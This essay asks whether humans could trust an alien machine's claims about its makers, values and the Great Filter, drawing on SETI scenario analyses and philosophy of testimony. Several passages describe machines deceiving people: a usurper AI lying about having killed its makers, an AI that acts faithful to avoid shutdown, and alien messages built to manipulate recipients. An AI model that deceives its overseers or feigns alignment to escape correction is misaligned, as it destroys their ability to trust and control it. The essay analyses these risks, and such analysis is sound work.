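# Could we believe what an alien machine intelligence told us about its own history and values?

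## What an alien machine might tell us, and what believing it would involve

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) uses astronomy and related sciences to look for intelligent life and technology beyond Earth. Researchers look for technosignatures, which the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026) defines as observable evidence of technology that extraterrestrial beings built or used. Examples include narrow-band radio signals, laser emission and artefacts. Nobody has confirmed a technosignature. As of September 2026, astronomers had found no concrete sign of alien life of any kind (Starr, 2026, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*). A check of the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS for technological signals also found nothing (Mogensen, 2026, *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS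 comes up empty*).

The alien speaker discussed here is therefore hypothetical. Suppose a machine from another civilization made contact and described where it came from, what it values and what became of other civilizations. Humans could not observe most of this for themselves, so anyone who believed it would be relying at least partly on the machine's word. Philosophers call such statements testimony, and the question is how far humans could trust testimony from such a speaker.

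### Why the speaker might be a machine

The usual argument for expecting alien intelligence to be artificial starts from time scales. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, noted that the oldest stars in our galaxy formed 10 to 11 billion years ago. If intelligence elsewhere took about as long to evolve as it did on Earth, the galaxy's first intelligent species appeared four to five billion years ago. Once a species has technology, its culture changes far faster than its biology, and Dick thought a few thousand years would be enough for it to build minds more capable than its own. Most intelligence in the universe would then be artificial, a situation Dick called the postbiological universe.

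Earth's history gives the argument some support. Humans had radio by 1900 and computers by 1945, as the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak points out in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. So a civilization we could hear by radio may be close to building thinking machines, or may have built them long ago. Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* adds that machine successors might last for billions of years, so we would be unlikely to hear from a civilization during its short biological phase.

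That an alien speaker would be a machine is a reasonable guess, but no more than that. Dick conceded that Earth is the only data point for the lifetime of a technological civilization, and that it yields only a minimum of about a hundred years. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) compares the two kinds of mind using the Drake equation, which estimates how many technological civilizations the galaxy holds by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of planets with life. The calculation favors artificial minds across a wide range of inputs, but it assumes that they dominate wherever both kinds coexist, which is a large part of what we want to know. There is also a historical reason for caution. In *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (2024), the historian Rebecca Charbonneau argues that SETI scientists have tended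 to project the worries of their own time onto alien civilizations, with nuclear war prominent during the Cold War and artificial intelligence (AI) now.

### Three channels

How far anyone could test the machine's statements would depend on how they arrived. The simplest channel is a one-way broadcast. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) distinguishes a beacon, which shows only that a transmitter exists, from an information-rich signal, which carries data, images or other recoverable content. People on Earth could record such a signal, share it, decode it and compare its claims about nature with their own measurements. They could not usefully question the machine, because an exchange would take about eight years even at the distance of the nearest star, and two thousand years at a thousand light years. Decoding would also be slow. In the project A Sign in Space, artists and scientists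 transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to work on. Volunteers extracted the signal within days but needed another year to decode the image inside it, a diagram of amino acids.

A broadcast could also carry a computer program, and a program can respond. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, explained how a sender might teach strangers a programming language. A primer would begin with lines such as "1 ? 1 = 2" and "2 ? 1 = 3", from which a reader can work out that the unknown symbol means addition. Similar puzzles would introduce comparison, branching, memory and reusable functions. With those operations the receivers could build an interpreter and run programs of any complexity, from a model of the sender's planetary system to, conceivably, an artificial mind. The light-speed delay would no longer matter, because the conversation would take place on Earth.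 The receivers could also stop the program, copy it, return it to an earlier state and ask the same question in other words. They might still not understand it. McConnell compares such a program to present-day AI systems, whose builders can run them but can't predict what they will do. Running an alien program would also carry dangers.

The third channel is a probe already in the solar system. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed the idea in 1960, when other astronomers were preparing to listen for distant transmitters. He doubted that an advanced society would keep a thousand powerful transmitters running for years on the chance that someone near one of a thousand stars was listening, and thought it more sensible to send a modest probe to each star. *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (Bracewell 1960) describes a probe that orbits in the zone where planets are temperate,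 draws power from the star and listens for radio signals. When the probe detects a transmission, it repeats it. The locals notice what seems to be an echo, delayed by seconds or minutes, and repeat the signal again to show that they have heard. The probe carries a large store of information and a computer that can converse, and Bracewell suggested that humans might teach it their language with a pictorial dictionary.

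Such a probe would be only minutes or hours away by radio, as Centauri Dreams' *Thinking about Bracewell Probes* (2026) points out, so people could question it at length. Unlike a transmitted program, it would remain under its own control and could refuse to answer or delay its reply. But investigators could also examine its materials and trajectory, whatever it chose to tell them.

### Three claims and two possible speakers

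One example will serve throughout. A machine makes contact and offers three statements:

- The origin claim: "My makers are alive and I serve them."
- The values claim: "I wish you no harm."
- The filter claim: "Most civilizations we watched were destroyed by machines they built."

A machine that made these claims might be faithful, still serving its makers or their wishes, or it might be a usurper that displaced or destroyed them. The origin claim bears most directly on which of the two is speaking, since a usurper that destroyed its makers could not truthfully make it. The values claim is a separate matter, because a faithful machine would be dangerous if its makers wanted our planet, and a usurper might not be hostile to anyone else. The filter claim could be true or false in either case.

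It may be unclear whom an alien machine means by "I." *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (2017), which classifies possible forms of contact, asks whether the entity we meet is the nearby machine or its more distant creator. A probe might be giving its own view or reciting a text its makers wrote before launch. If it is reciting, "I wish you no harm" describes the intentions of beings who may have lived a very long time ago.

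### Alignment and the Great Filter

The origin claim concerns alignment, the degree to which a machine's aims match what its makers intended or would endorse. Builders of AI worry about alignment because good behaviour does not establish what a machine is aiming at. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if people learned an AI system had dangerous goals and the ability to reach them, they would have good grounds to shut it down, so a system with such goals gains by misleading them. A machine that serves its makers may therefore act the same for a long time as one that is waiting to turn against them. Nobody on Earth has watched a machine far more capable than its makers for centuries to see which kind it was, but a truthful alien machine could report how one turned out. If it had stayed faithful for a million years, people building AI would know that lasting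 alignment is possible and would want to know how its makers had achieved it. If it had overthrown its makers, they would know that at least one civilization had failed to achieve it.

The filter claim concerns the Great Filter, whatever step or steps make it rare for dead matter to become a lasting civilization visible across space. The idea is meant to explain why we have found no other civilizations, even though planets are plentiful and the galaxy is old. Charbonneau explains that the filter may lie behind us, in some evolutionary step that life on Earth was lucky to get past, or ahead of us, in a disaster such as self-destruction by technology. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky wrote in 1965 that one of the crises awaiting a young civilization might be fatal, and gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example.

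Bracewell's paper shows how strongly the lifespan of technological societies affects the distance between them. Bracewell assumed ten billion suitable stars in the galaxy, each needing on average five billion years to produce a technological society. If those societies last five million years, one suitable star in a thousand has one at any given time, and the nearest is about 100 light years away. If they last 500 years, only one in ten million does, and the nearest is about 2,000 light years away. The galaxy would still contain a thousand such societies, with about two collapsing every year. Bracewell imagined that a few might avoid collapse and grow very old, and that in their experience young societies "would usually have burnt themselves out" before anyone could reach them. A member of that group could make the filter claim from observation.

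If the filter claim were true, it would mean that the danger AI builders now speculate about had already destroyed other civilizations, and that it lay in their own near future. If the filter were instead some early accident of biology, they could learn nothing about machines from the silence of the sky. However, machines that destroy their makers might survive and be visible, so the claim explains the silence only if those machines usually perish too, or keep quiet.

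The physicist Philip Morrison called SETI the "archaeology of the future" because other civilizations might show us what we could become. Charbonneau finds this way of thinking highly deterministic, and the same objection applies to learning from an alien machine's history. Its makers may have built it by methods that no human laboratory uses, in a society unlike any on Earth, so even a true account of what happened to them might not apply to us.

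### How a statement can mislead

A statement can mislead people who misunderstand it, even if the speaker is neither lying nor mistaken. Garrett warns that AI systems trained on human languages and images may impose familiar readings on an alien signal and produce a translation that is fluent, coherent and wrong. A genuine message may also allow more than one coherent interpretation. In the origin claim, for example, "serve" might translate a word that can mean obeying living masters, tending their graves, or carrying on a project they would have hated.

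A speaker may also be insincere, meaning it does not believe what it says. For example, a usurper that remembers killing its makers but says they are alive is insincere.

The speaker may also be sincere but mistaken. A probe that left home ten thousand years ago may believe its makers are alive when they died out long ago. A machine may have drifted from its original purpose so gradually, or had its memory altered so thoroughly, that it thinks it is still faithful to that purpose when its makers would disagree. The risk of error is even greater with the filter claim, because to get it right the speaker must have observed a representative sample of civilizations and correctly identified what killed them. If it found ruins and active machines together, it might blame the machines for a collapse that had some other cause.

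Reliable testimony requires both sincerity, which is saying what one believes, and competence, which is having correct beliefs. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI systems, treats integrity and competence as separate dimensions of trustworthiness in both machines and people. It observes that users overrate the competence of current language models because the models sound eloquent and confident. People would overrate an alien machine that spoke excellent English for the same reason. We would need separate evidence that it was honest and that it was well informed.

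### What the speaker's existence shows without its words

We would learn some things from contact whether or not the machine told the truth. Even a beacon with no content would show that humanity is not alone. A talking machine would also show that some civilization had advanced far enough to build it, and that the machine or its signal had crossed interstellar space. Whatever the Great Filter is, it did not stop that civilization before it reached this stage.

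We could not tell from the machine's existence alone what had happened to its makers. Dick's argument predicts that old intelligences will mostly be artificial, whether biological beings had willingly handed control to machines, merged with them or been killed by them. To tell these histories apart, we would need the machine's own account or physical evidence about its past.

Under the International Academy of Astronautics' declaration, discoverers should have several facilities and organisations examine a candidate, using different instruments and methods, before they announce that it comes from an extraterrestrial intelligence. Their report should include any information content they detect. The declaration has no test of whether that content is true, so a signal could pass every stage of verification even if its content were entirely false.

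### Weighing testimony

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

**prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds**

The prior odds compare how probable two hypotheses are before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. With testimony, the evidence is that the speaker made the statement, so the ratio depends on how likely the speaker was to make it under each hypothesis.

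Suppose a driver returns to a car park and finds a dented door. A red van was parked nearby, and the driver puts the odds that it did the damage at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. A passer-by then says that the van did it. If the van was responsible, a passer-by would say so perhaps 80 per cent of the time. If it was not, a passer-by might blame it by mistake 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives 8 to 3, a probability of about 73 per cent.

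Suppose instead that the witness owns the blue car on the other side of the dented door. The owner would blame the van 90 per cent of the time if it had caused the dent, and 80 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The ratio falls to 1.125, and the probability rises only from 25 to about 27 per cent. The driver has learned almost nothing from the owner's statement, even though it is the same as before and may well be true.

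The alien machine could be like either witness. A faithful machine would very probably make the origin claim, because the claim would be true and the machine would seldom have a reason to hide it. How strongly the claim suggests a faithful machine rather than a usurper therefore depends mainly on how often a usurper would make it too, which depends on what the usurper would gain.

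## SETI scenario analyses: why a message might be false

Science fiction writers asked before scientists did what an alien might gain by lying. In 1961, a year after the first radio search for alien signals, the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a serial by the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and the writer John Elliot. Astronomers in the story receive instructions for building an advanced computer. Some characters distrust the senders, but the technology is too attractive to turn down, and the computer proves hostile to humanity. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) traces the idea of a downloaded alien AI to this serial.

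Researchers have since turned such stories into scenario analyses, describing ways that contact could go and working out the consequences of each. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) explain in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* that the scenarios serve as a kind of training. A real encounter probably wouldn't match any scenario in detail, but people who had thought through many of them would recognise patterns more quickly. The patterns useful for judging an alien machine's claims are the reasons a speaker might have for saying something untrue.

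### From fiction to risk analysis

The roboticist Hans Moravec took up the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Turchin's 2018 paper *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* summarises Moravec's version, in which a program arrives from space, promises its new owners great opportunities, deceives them, and uses their planet's resources to send copies of itself to other worlds. The program has no particular interest in Earth and makes promises only to get itself sent onward.

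Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, raised the subject at SETI conferences and in journals. Carrigan (2004), in *The Ultimate Hacker*, compared alien signals to samples from other planets, which might carry biological contamination, and suggested that signals could contain harmful information too. Critics replied that no alien could write code for computers it had never seen. Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, accepted that a civilization within a few dozen light years could send us digital data, but found other parts of Carrigan's hypothesis unsupportable. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute also saw little to worry about, because radio searches average the signals they collect, which destroys any detailed content (iTnews, *ET could hack internet*).

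These are good replies to the fear of an alien computer virus, but they don't help much with false statements. A false statement can mislead anyone who understands it, so it doesn't have to be compatible with our computers. Averaging would protect us only until astronomers observed the source again with equipment that could record the content, which they would be very keen to do after a confirmed detection.

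Carrigan's second paper, published in 2006, paid more attention to the human audience. According to Turchin, it raised the possibility of bait that would encourage people to build a dangerous device. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes its point that a message could easily be so large that its "underlying intent" would not be apparent. Such a message would be hard to judge as testimony, because we usually assess strangers partly by whether everything they tell us is consistent, and no group of people could read a message that large closely enough to check.

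Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, imagined a message that opens with a claim about the sender's values, "We are friends", and offers a galactic library in the form of an AI that will answer our questions. They also considered a one-line threat to blow up the sun tomorrow, which might cause panic even if it were false. Their main conclusion was that nobody could be certain of containing a complex message, so anyone who would accept no risk would have to destroy it.

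News reports concentrated on the risk. Cosmos ran the story under a headline advising people not to open alien communications. Universe Today told readers that Hippke and Learned wanted signals vetted or decontaminated first, although they had argued that reliable decontamination was impossible. They thought the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, and in the last lines of the paper they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

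In 2026, Michael Garrett, who led the revision of SETI's protocols, told Cooper that the concern about dangerous messages is "legitimate". Garrett also described a friendly scenario, in which a civilization transmits a language model so that strangers can learn about its world. Cooper considers SETI safe overall and worries more that governments would hoard or fight over whatever they received. Hoarding would make a false message harder to expose, because fewer people could examine it.

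### False offers and false warnings

Turchin gives the most detailed account of what a deceptive sender might say. Four kinds of false offer could persuade strangers to carry out a message's instructions:

- The senders offer aid. They describe their program as a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems, and lie about its goals.
- The senders offer power. Whoever follows the instructions first will dominate all the other recipients, so the recipients start to race each other.
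- The senders offer protection. They report that an enemy civilization threatens us and invite us into an alliance, which requires us to build an installation to their design.
- The senders offer access. We can join a galactic network and use its databases if we build a more powerful receiver.

Some of these offers would be easier to test than others. A sender offering aid might supply medicines that work and lie only about its purpose, which trials of the medicines would not reveal. The enemy civilization and the galactic network would be too far away to inspect. The offer of power could be true, but it would still be dangerous because governments would race for it, and one that feared losing would not stop to check anything. Turchin accepts that any of the offers might be genuine and describes circumstances in which accepting one would be reasonable.

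A sender might also disguise the message as a private communication between other civilizations that we intercepted by accident. Turchin mentions this only in passing, but the trick is clever because we tend to assume that a speaker who doesn't know we are listening has no reason to deceive us.

Turchin imagines a message warning us not to experiment with a certain particle because the experiment would destroy our planet. An altruistic civilization might send this warning to save us, but a rival might send it to keep us from acquiring a useful technology. We could not safely run the experiment to find out, and if we obeyed the warning, we would never learn whether it was true.

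The filter claim, "Most civilizations we watched were destroyed by machines they built," works the same way. If humans believed it, they might slow down or abandon the development of AI. A machine that cared about us would want that if the claim were true, and a machine that wanted no competitors would want it in either case. Because a machine could have a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true, hearing it is weaker evidence that it is true.

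A usurper could gain from making this claim, even though it encourages suspicion of machines in general. The running example pairs it with the origin claim, "My makers are alive and I serve them." Together, the two claims present the speaker as a rare success in a field where almost everyone else has died, so anybody building AI would be inclined to accept its advice. This amounts to Turchin's offer of protection, with our own future machines as the enemy.

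The usual objection is that a sender can't tailor a deception to hearers it knows nothing about. Human con artists study their victims, but a sender a thousand light years away would not know what humans want, whom they trust or what would frighten them. As we have seen, it would also be hard for us to extract any definite meaning from its signal. Turchin replies that a sender with many earlier successes would have learned what works on a typical young civilization. But this assumes a long record of successful deception, which is part of what Turchin is trying to establish.

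Still, the four offers don't require much knowledge of the audience. Nearly any species that builds radio telescopes will have unsolved problems, possible enemies and some curiosity. The objection is also much weaker if the speaker can hold a conversation. A program running on our computers, or a probe that had listened to our broadcasts for decades, could learn what we want and adjust its story. A channel that let us question the machine would therefore also make it easier for the machine to deceive us.

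### Misleading statements from friendly speakers

Baum and colleagues sort contact scenarios by whether they would be beneficial, neutral or harmful to humanity. One beneficial scenario, which the astronomer Carl Sagan had raised, is a message with advice on how to avoid technological catastrophe. Some harmful scenarios involve false or dangerous information, such as a broadcast that persuades people to do something that seems harmless but ends in disaster. Harmful scenarios outnumber the others, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They assigned no probabilities, and it is easy to think of many ways something could go wrong even if it usually goes right.

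Their analysis of motives suggests that an alien's statement of its values would reassure us less than it seems to. They distinguish selfish aliens, who care only about their own civilization, from universalist ones, who value something such as life or happiness wherever it occurs. A selfish civilization might attack us for resources. A universalist one might attack because it believed that our resources could support more life without us, or that our rapid expansion threatened other civilizations. It could sincerely tell us that it wished us no harm, then conclude with regret that harming us was necessary.

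A well-meaning speaker can also cause harm by accident. Baum and colleagues list disease, invasive species, failed physics experiments and the demoralizing effect of meeting a far superior culture. They also describe a benevolent civilization that builds an AI and loses control of it, after which the AI damages other worlds. If that AI reached us, we couldn't infer what it would do from its makers' good intentions.

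Friendly speakers may also mislead deliberately by leaving out their faults, as our own messages illustrate. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry records with music, greetings and pictures of life on Earth. The anthropologist John Traphagan told KUST Review that the records are not an entirely honest portrait of humanity, and that "lying by omission is a form of dishonesty." Douglas Vakoch, who was in charge of composing interstellar messages at the SETI Institute, has argued for including our mistakes and our most horrifying behaviour. As Gizmodo's *Let's Put Our Worst Foot Forward With Alien Intelligences* explains the idea, an advanced species that received only the flattering version would probably conclude that we lacked self-awareness.

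Baum and colleagues, by contrast, want humans to reveal less. They advise against transmitting details of our biology, which an enemy could use to design a weapon, and against appearing to be a rapidly expanding civilization. They suggest leaving out evidence of environmental damage but not denying it, in case the aliens already know and catch us in a lie. They recommend this selective disclosure because the aliens' intentions are unknown, not out of ill will, and an alien speaker would be in the same position with us.

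Fear could lead a speaker to lie as well as to leave things out. In an exchange with the former diplomat Michael Michaud, the science writer Keith Cooper describes a suggestion by the anthropologist Jerome Barkow that intelligence might evolve in "a fear-filled species, hypersensitive to danger" (Michaud and Cooper (2011), in *SETI*). Cooper also cites the physicist Adrian Kent, who proposed that the galaxy seems silent because civilizations that attract attention fall victim to predators. A lone probe from such a background, whose makers are extinct, might tell us that they are still alive so that we would fear retaliation if we attacked it. The machine might still be faithful to its makers' wishes, so if we discovered the lie, we could not immediately conclude that we were dealing with a usurper.

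A friendly speaker's information may also be out of date, as with the probe that has no record of its makers' deaths. In James Gunn's 1972 novel *The Listeners*, humanity receives the accumulated knowledge of a people near the star Capella, but those people are dead, and automatic equipment has kept transmitting.

### Would deceptive messages outnumber honest ones?

Broadcasting to the stars is expensive, and it is not obvious why a civilization would do it. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), Cooper finds that the forms of altruism biologists recognise explain it badly. Animals help their relatives, but aliens are not related to us. Animals also help others who may return the favour, but a reply from another star could take centuries or millennia and might never come. Cooper concludes that a civilization would need some special reason to transmit, such as spreading a religion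 or leaving a last message before dying out. If so, the civilizations we hear from will not be a fair sample of those that exist.

Turchin builds an argument on this kind of bias. Consider a message that induces whoever receives it to transmit further copies. Humanity spends less than a million dollars a year on deliberate messages to aliens, which Turchin puts at about one hundred-millionth of its resources. A civilization that such a message had taken over would devote a large share of its resources to sending it on, much as an organism does to reproduction. Turchin estimates that it would transmit about ten million times as much as an ordinary civilization. (This figure corresponds to spending a tenth of everything it had.) The odds that a message we receive is of the self-spreading kind are then:

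**(self-spreading sources ÷ ordinary civilizations) × how many times more each self-spreading source transmits**

If there were one self-spreading source for every ten million ordinary civilizations, and it transmitted ten million times as much as each of them, we would be as likely to hear from that one bad source as from all the others combined. The result depends heavily on how much the source transmits. At only 1,000 times the output of an ordinary civilization, the odds of hearing from it would fall to 1 to 10,000, and there would have to be one self-spreading source per thousand ordinary civilizations to make the odds even.

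| Output of a self-spreading source, relative to an ordinary civilization | Chance that a message is self-spreading, with one such source per ten million civilizations | The same chance, with one per ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 times | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 times | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 0.01% | 9% |

The figure of ten million comes from humanity's present budget, and Turchin assumes that more advanced civilizations would spend about the same tiny share. They might spend more. If a society spent one ten-thousandth of its resources on messages, which would still be a minor expense, the ratio would drop to 1,000. The calculation also equates output with the chance of being heard, but a source that sent the same signal ten million times toward the same stars would not reach ten million times as many listeners.

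If the argument works, a message could be false without anyone having lied. Turchin notes that the process could begin by accident, for instance with an innocent research program that changed over many copies. The wording that persuaded the most listeners would then become the most common, whether or not it was true. A message might include "I wish you no harm" because earlier versions without that sentence were no longer being copied. True statements could spread in the same way if they were persuasive, so we could learn very little from the presence of a reassuring sentence.

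However, the argument applies only to messages that contain a request. A statement about the speaker's origin alone gives no one a reason to pass it on. If an alien machine answered our questions and never proposed that we build, run or send anything, Turchin's selection process would poorly explain its answers.

Sagan made a selection argument for the opposite conclusion. According to Gizmodo, he believed that overly aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves before they became advanced, leaving only the good ones. But a species can be peaceful at home and dangerous to outsiders. Cooper gives the examples of a xenophobic civilization that never fights itself and a dictatorship that keeps its planet at peace. Turchin could also accept that Sagan was right about nearly every civilization, since the calculation above needs only one exception in ten million.

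A more damaging objection is that if a hostile civilization can cross space almost as fast as its signals, at any given time few places will have received its signals but not its settlers. Suppose that it starts transmitting and expanding at the same moment, and that its settlers travel at a constant fraction *v* of the speed of light. The signals and the settlers each spread out in a sphere, and the share of the signals' sphere that the settlers have not yet reached is 1 − *v*³. At half the speed of light, that share is 87.5 per cent. At 90 per cent of light speed it is 27 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is only 3 per cent.

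Turchin acknowledges that near-light travel would make deceptive messages pointless, but he identifies two situations in which they would still be worth sending. In one, interstellar travel is impractical and our galaxy contains many civilizations that try to influence each other by radio. In the other, civilizations are about a hundred million light years apart and spread at between a tenth and half the speed of light. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, call a deceptive message the most immediate danger from aliens, but they also assume that travel near the speed of light is possible, which would make such messages rare. They list reasons why expansion might be slower, including the energy required, damage from interstellar gas and the time needed to speed up and slow down.

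We would also expect to see an expansive sender if it were nearby. Baum and colleagues reason that if a civilization could sustain exponential growth across the galaxy, we would probably have detected one by now, so such civilizations either don't exist or can't sustain that growth. They allow for exceptions, such as a civilization that collapsed, recovered and resumed expanding. Turchin's theory has a similar problem, because competition among self-spreading messages should fill the sky with the strongest signals, and Turchin concedes that astronomers don't observe this.

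Despite these objections, if we ever identified a deceptive message of this kind, it would be some evidence of a dangerous future for civilizations like ours. A self-spreading message can succeed only if new civilizations keep appearing and most of them fail to grow into rivals that would occupy the space themselves. Turchin thinks the most likely explanation for such failures is that young civilizations tend to go extinct. The message would therefore support part of the filter claim even if we believed nothing the speaker told us, although it would not show that machines were the cause.

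Turchin's overall assessment is milder than the arithmetic suggests. He calls the combinations of conditions that would allow an attack by message "not very probable", and argues for precautions because of how much we could lose.

### How common are dishonest senders?

Michaud, the principal author of the first SETI protocol, thinks that researchers have let convenience shape their picture of aliens. Early advocates of SETI described altruistic philosopher-kings partly because their speculative project needed public support and a hopeful story was easier to sell. Television producers prefer invasions for a similar reason. Michaud thinks we have no basis for assuming that other civilizations would welcome contact or be hostile. Human history suggests to him that civilizations are neither by nature, and that their behaviour depends on circumstances.

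Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, used humanity as a model to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy are hostile. Caballero calculated each country's share of the invasions carried out by 51 countries between 1915 and 2022, weighted the shares by military spending, added them up and divided by the number of countries in the world. This gave a 0.026 per cent probability that humanity would invade another civilization, with an upper limit of 0.028 per cent. Invasions had become about 1.15 per cent less frequent each year over the previous half century while energy use had grown, so Caballero projected the decline forward some 260 years, to when humanity would be able to use the energy of an entire planet. That reduced the probability to 0.0014 per cent. Multiplying by 15,785, a high estimate of the number of civilizations in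 the galaxy, gives 0.22 malicious civilizations.

The first step is flawed because a country's share of all invasions is not the probability that it will invade anybody. If every country had invaded its neighbours ten times as often, the shares would be the same, and so would Caballero's estimate of how dangerous humanity is. The projection also depends heavily on the assumed decline, without which the same method yields about 4.4 malicious civilizations, or 20 times as many. Finally, the estimate concerns invasion, but a civilization could lie to us without being able to travel. Hippke and Learned point out that a malicious message is much cheaper than a fleet of battleships, which also weakens the common argument that powerful aliens would have no need to lie.

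Another published estimate starts from the objections to Turchin's theory. Its author gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them, such as near-light expansion or the absence of visible aliens, makes the danger from received signals minimal. If they all fail, the author thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that SETI will cause human extinction within the next thousand years. Together, these figures give a risk of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The author calls the estimate "highly non-robust", and lowering the confidence in the objections from 99 to 90 per cent would make the result ten times as high.

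Even if these numbers were reliable, they would be of limited use for judging testimony, because they measure danger rather than honesty. A hostile speaker may tell the truth when that helps it, and a harmless one may lie out of fear. We would need to know how often machines of each kind make a given claim. Scenario analysis can show that a usurper has motives for claiming to serve living makers, and that a faithful machine whose makers are dead might have some too, but it can't show how common those motives are or how often machines act on them. A usurper might claim to serve living makers nine times in ten or one time in ten, and either rate would be consistent with every scenario described since 1961.

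## Philosophical thought experiments: is an alien's word any reason to believe?

People who heard from an alien machine would have to decide what to believe without knowing how often such machines tell the truth. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what a hearer should do in that position. They mostly discuss ordinary cases, such as asking a stranger the time, but in one of their best-known thought experiments the speaker is an alien.

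### Hume, Reid and the starting point

David Hume, writing in 1748 about reports of miracles, held that we trust what people tell us only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* spells out the inference: someone tells me something, people like this have usually been right about such things, so this person is probably right now. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, defines it as the view that the hearer needs evidence that does not itself come from testimony. A machine's assurance that it was honest would not meet this requirement, because the assurance would itself be testimony.

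Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned. But small children trust most, and experience makes them more careful. Reid concluded that we are born with a disposition to believe others and are right to follow it. Today's non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to, called a defeater, such as evidence that the speaker often lies.

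Reductionism seems to demand too much of ordinary people. Alvin Plantinga describes a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country. The child surely learns something, although he has never checked his father's record on geography. James Van Cleve replies for the reductionists that over his lifetime he has checked thousands of statements, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to directions to a restroom. He thinks the number of successful checks is what counts. Non-reductionism has the opposite problem, because it lets us believe anyone we have no reason to doubt, which seems gullible.

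A reductionist would not believe an alien machine at first, because nobody would have checked anything it said. Successful checks would help, but perhaps less than we would like. Jennifer Lackey points out that testimony is so varied that a good record with one kind does not support trusting another. Reports about Greece 2,500 years ago, for example, are very different from reports about objects in the next room. Similarly, if the machine had been right about a hundred nearby stars, that would give us little reason to trust what it said about its makers.

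Reid's view rests on human nature, though it seems more favorable to trusting aliens. Plantinga argues that testimony counts as evidence only because humans are made to trust one another, in surroundings where speakers generally tell the truth. Our credulity developed among humans, and nothing in that history suggests it would be reliable with other speakers.

### The diary in the forest

Lackey devised the alien case as a counterexample to non-reductionism and first published it in 2006 in *It Takes Two to Tango*. *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (Perrine 2014) quotes a version in which Sam, an average human being, is walking through a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. He loses sight of her and picks up the book, which seems to be a diary in English.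 After reading the first page, he believes that tigers have eaten some of the author's people while they were exploring Earth. Lackey stipulates that the book really is a diary in English, that its author is reliable and that the statement is true.

Sam knows none of this, and Lackey describes three ways in which the book could have misled him:

- The aliens may have a custom of deceiving others when they testify.
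- They may write in "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the sign for negation to affirm things.
- What they call diaries may be what we call science fiction.

Sam has no evidence for or against any of these possibilities. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe the diary, and concludes that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, as well as having no reason to doubt them. This is not a full return to Hume, because in Lackey's view positive reasons are necessary but not sufficient, and the speaker must also be reliable.

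Some non-reductionists don't share the intuition that Sam is irrational. The philosopher Christopher Green offers a parallel from eyesight. Suppose you find yourself in a strange place, looking at objects through what seems to be a window but might be a television screen showing a magnified image of something far away. If you can rationally believe your eyes without first ruling out the screen, Green asks, why can't Sam rationally believe the diary?

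In the Twenglish example, suppose Sam is sure that the author is truthful but thinks the diary is equally likely to be in English or Twenglish. The diary then has a 50 per cent chance of reading as if tigers ate the explorers, whether or not they did. The likelihood ratio is 1, so Sam learns nothing from the sentence. If he had grounds for being 90 per cent confident that the language was English, the ratio would be 9. Lackey's verdict follows if Sam's ignorance of the language means he should treat the two as equally likely, but that is debatable.

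Sam could also read more of the diary. If it were written in Twenglish, its description of the forest would read as if there were no trees, so a few pages about familiar things would expose the language. Fiction would be harder to detect, because novels describe real forests too, and a deceiver who described the forest accurately would be the hardest to detect.

The content of a statement can also count in its favour. In 1834 the philosopher Bernard Bolzano argued that even an unreliable witness may be credible if the witness is unlikely to have invented that particular story. Winfried Löffler, in a collection of abstracts from the Austrian Ludwig Wittgenstein Society (2011), finds this point plausible, though he considers Bolzano's formal treatment of it defective. The argument supports the diary a little, since an alien making things up could have written about almost anything, and tigers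 are an odd choice. It doesn't support the origin claim, "My makers are alive and I serve them," because a usurper would readily think of saying that.

### Does the novelty of the source defeat the belief?

Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam doesn't know about the tigers, but thinks non-reductionists can explain why. Adults know a lot about how testimony goes wrong. They also know from experience that some strange possibilities, such as a language that only looks like English, are too rare among humans to worry about. But Sam's experience is all with humans, so he can't dismiss those possibilities for an alien. Perrine concludes only that Sam should be unsure whether the diary is reliable, not that he should think it unreliable. This doubt is a defeater even if it never occurs to him.

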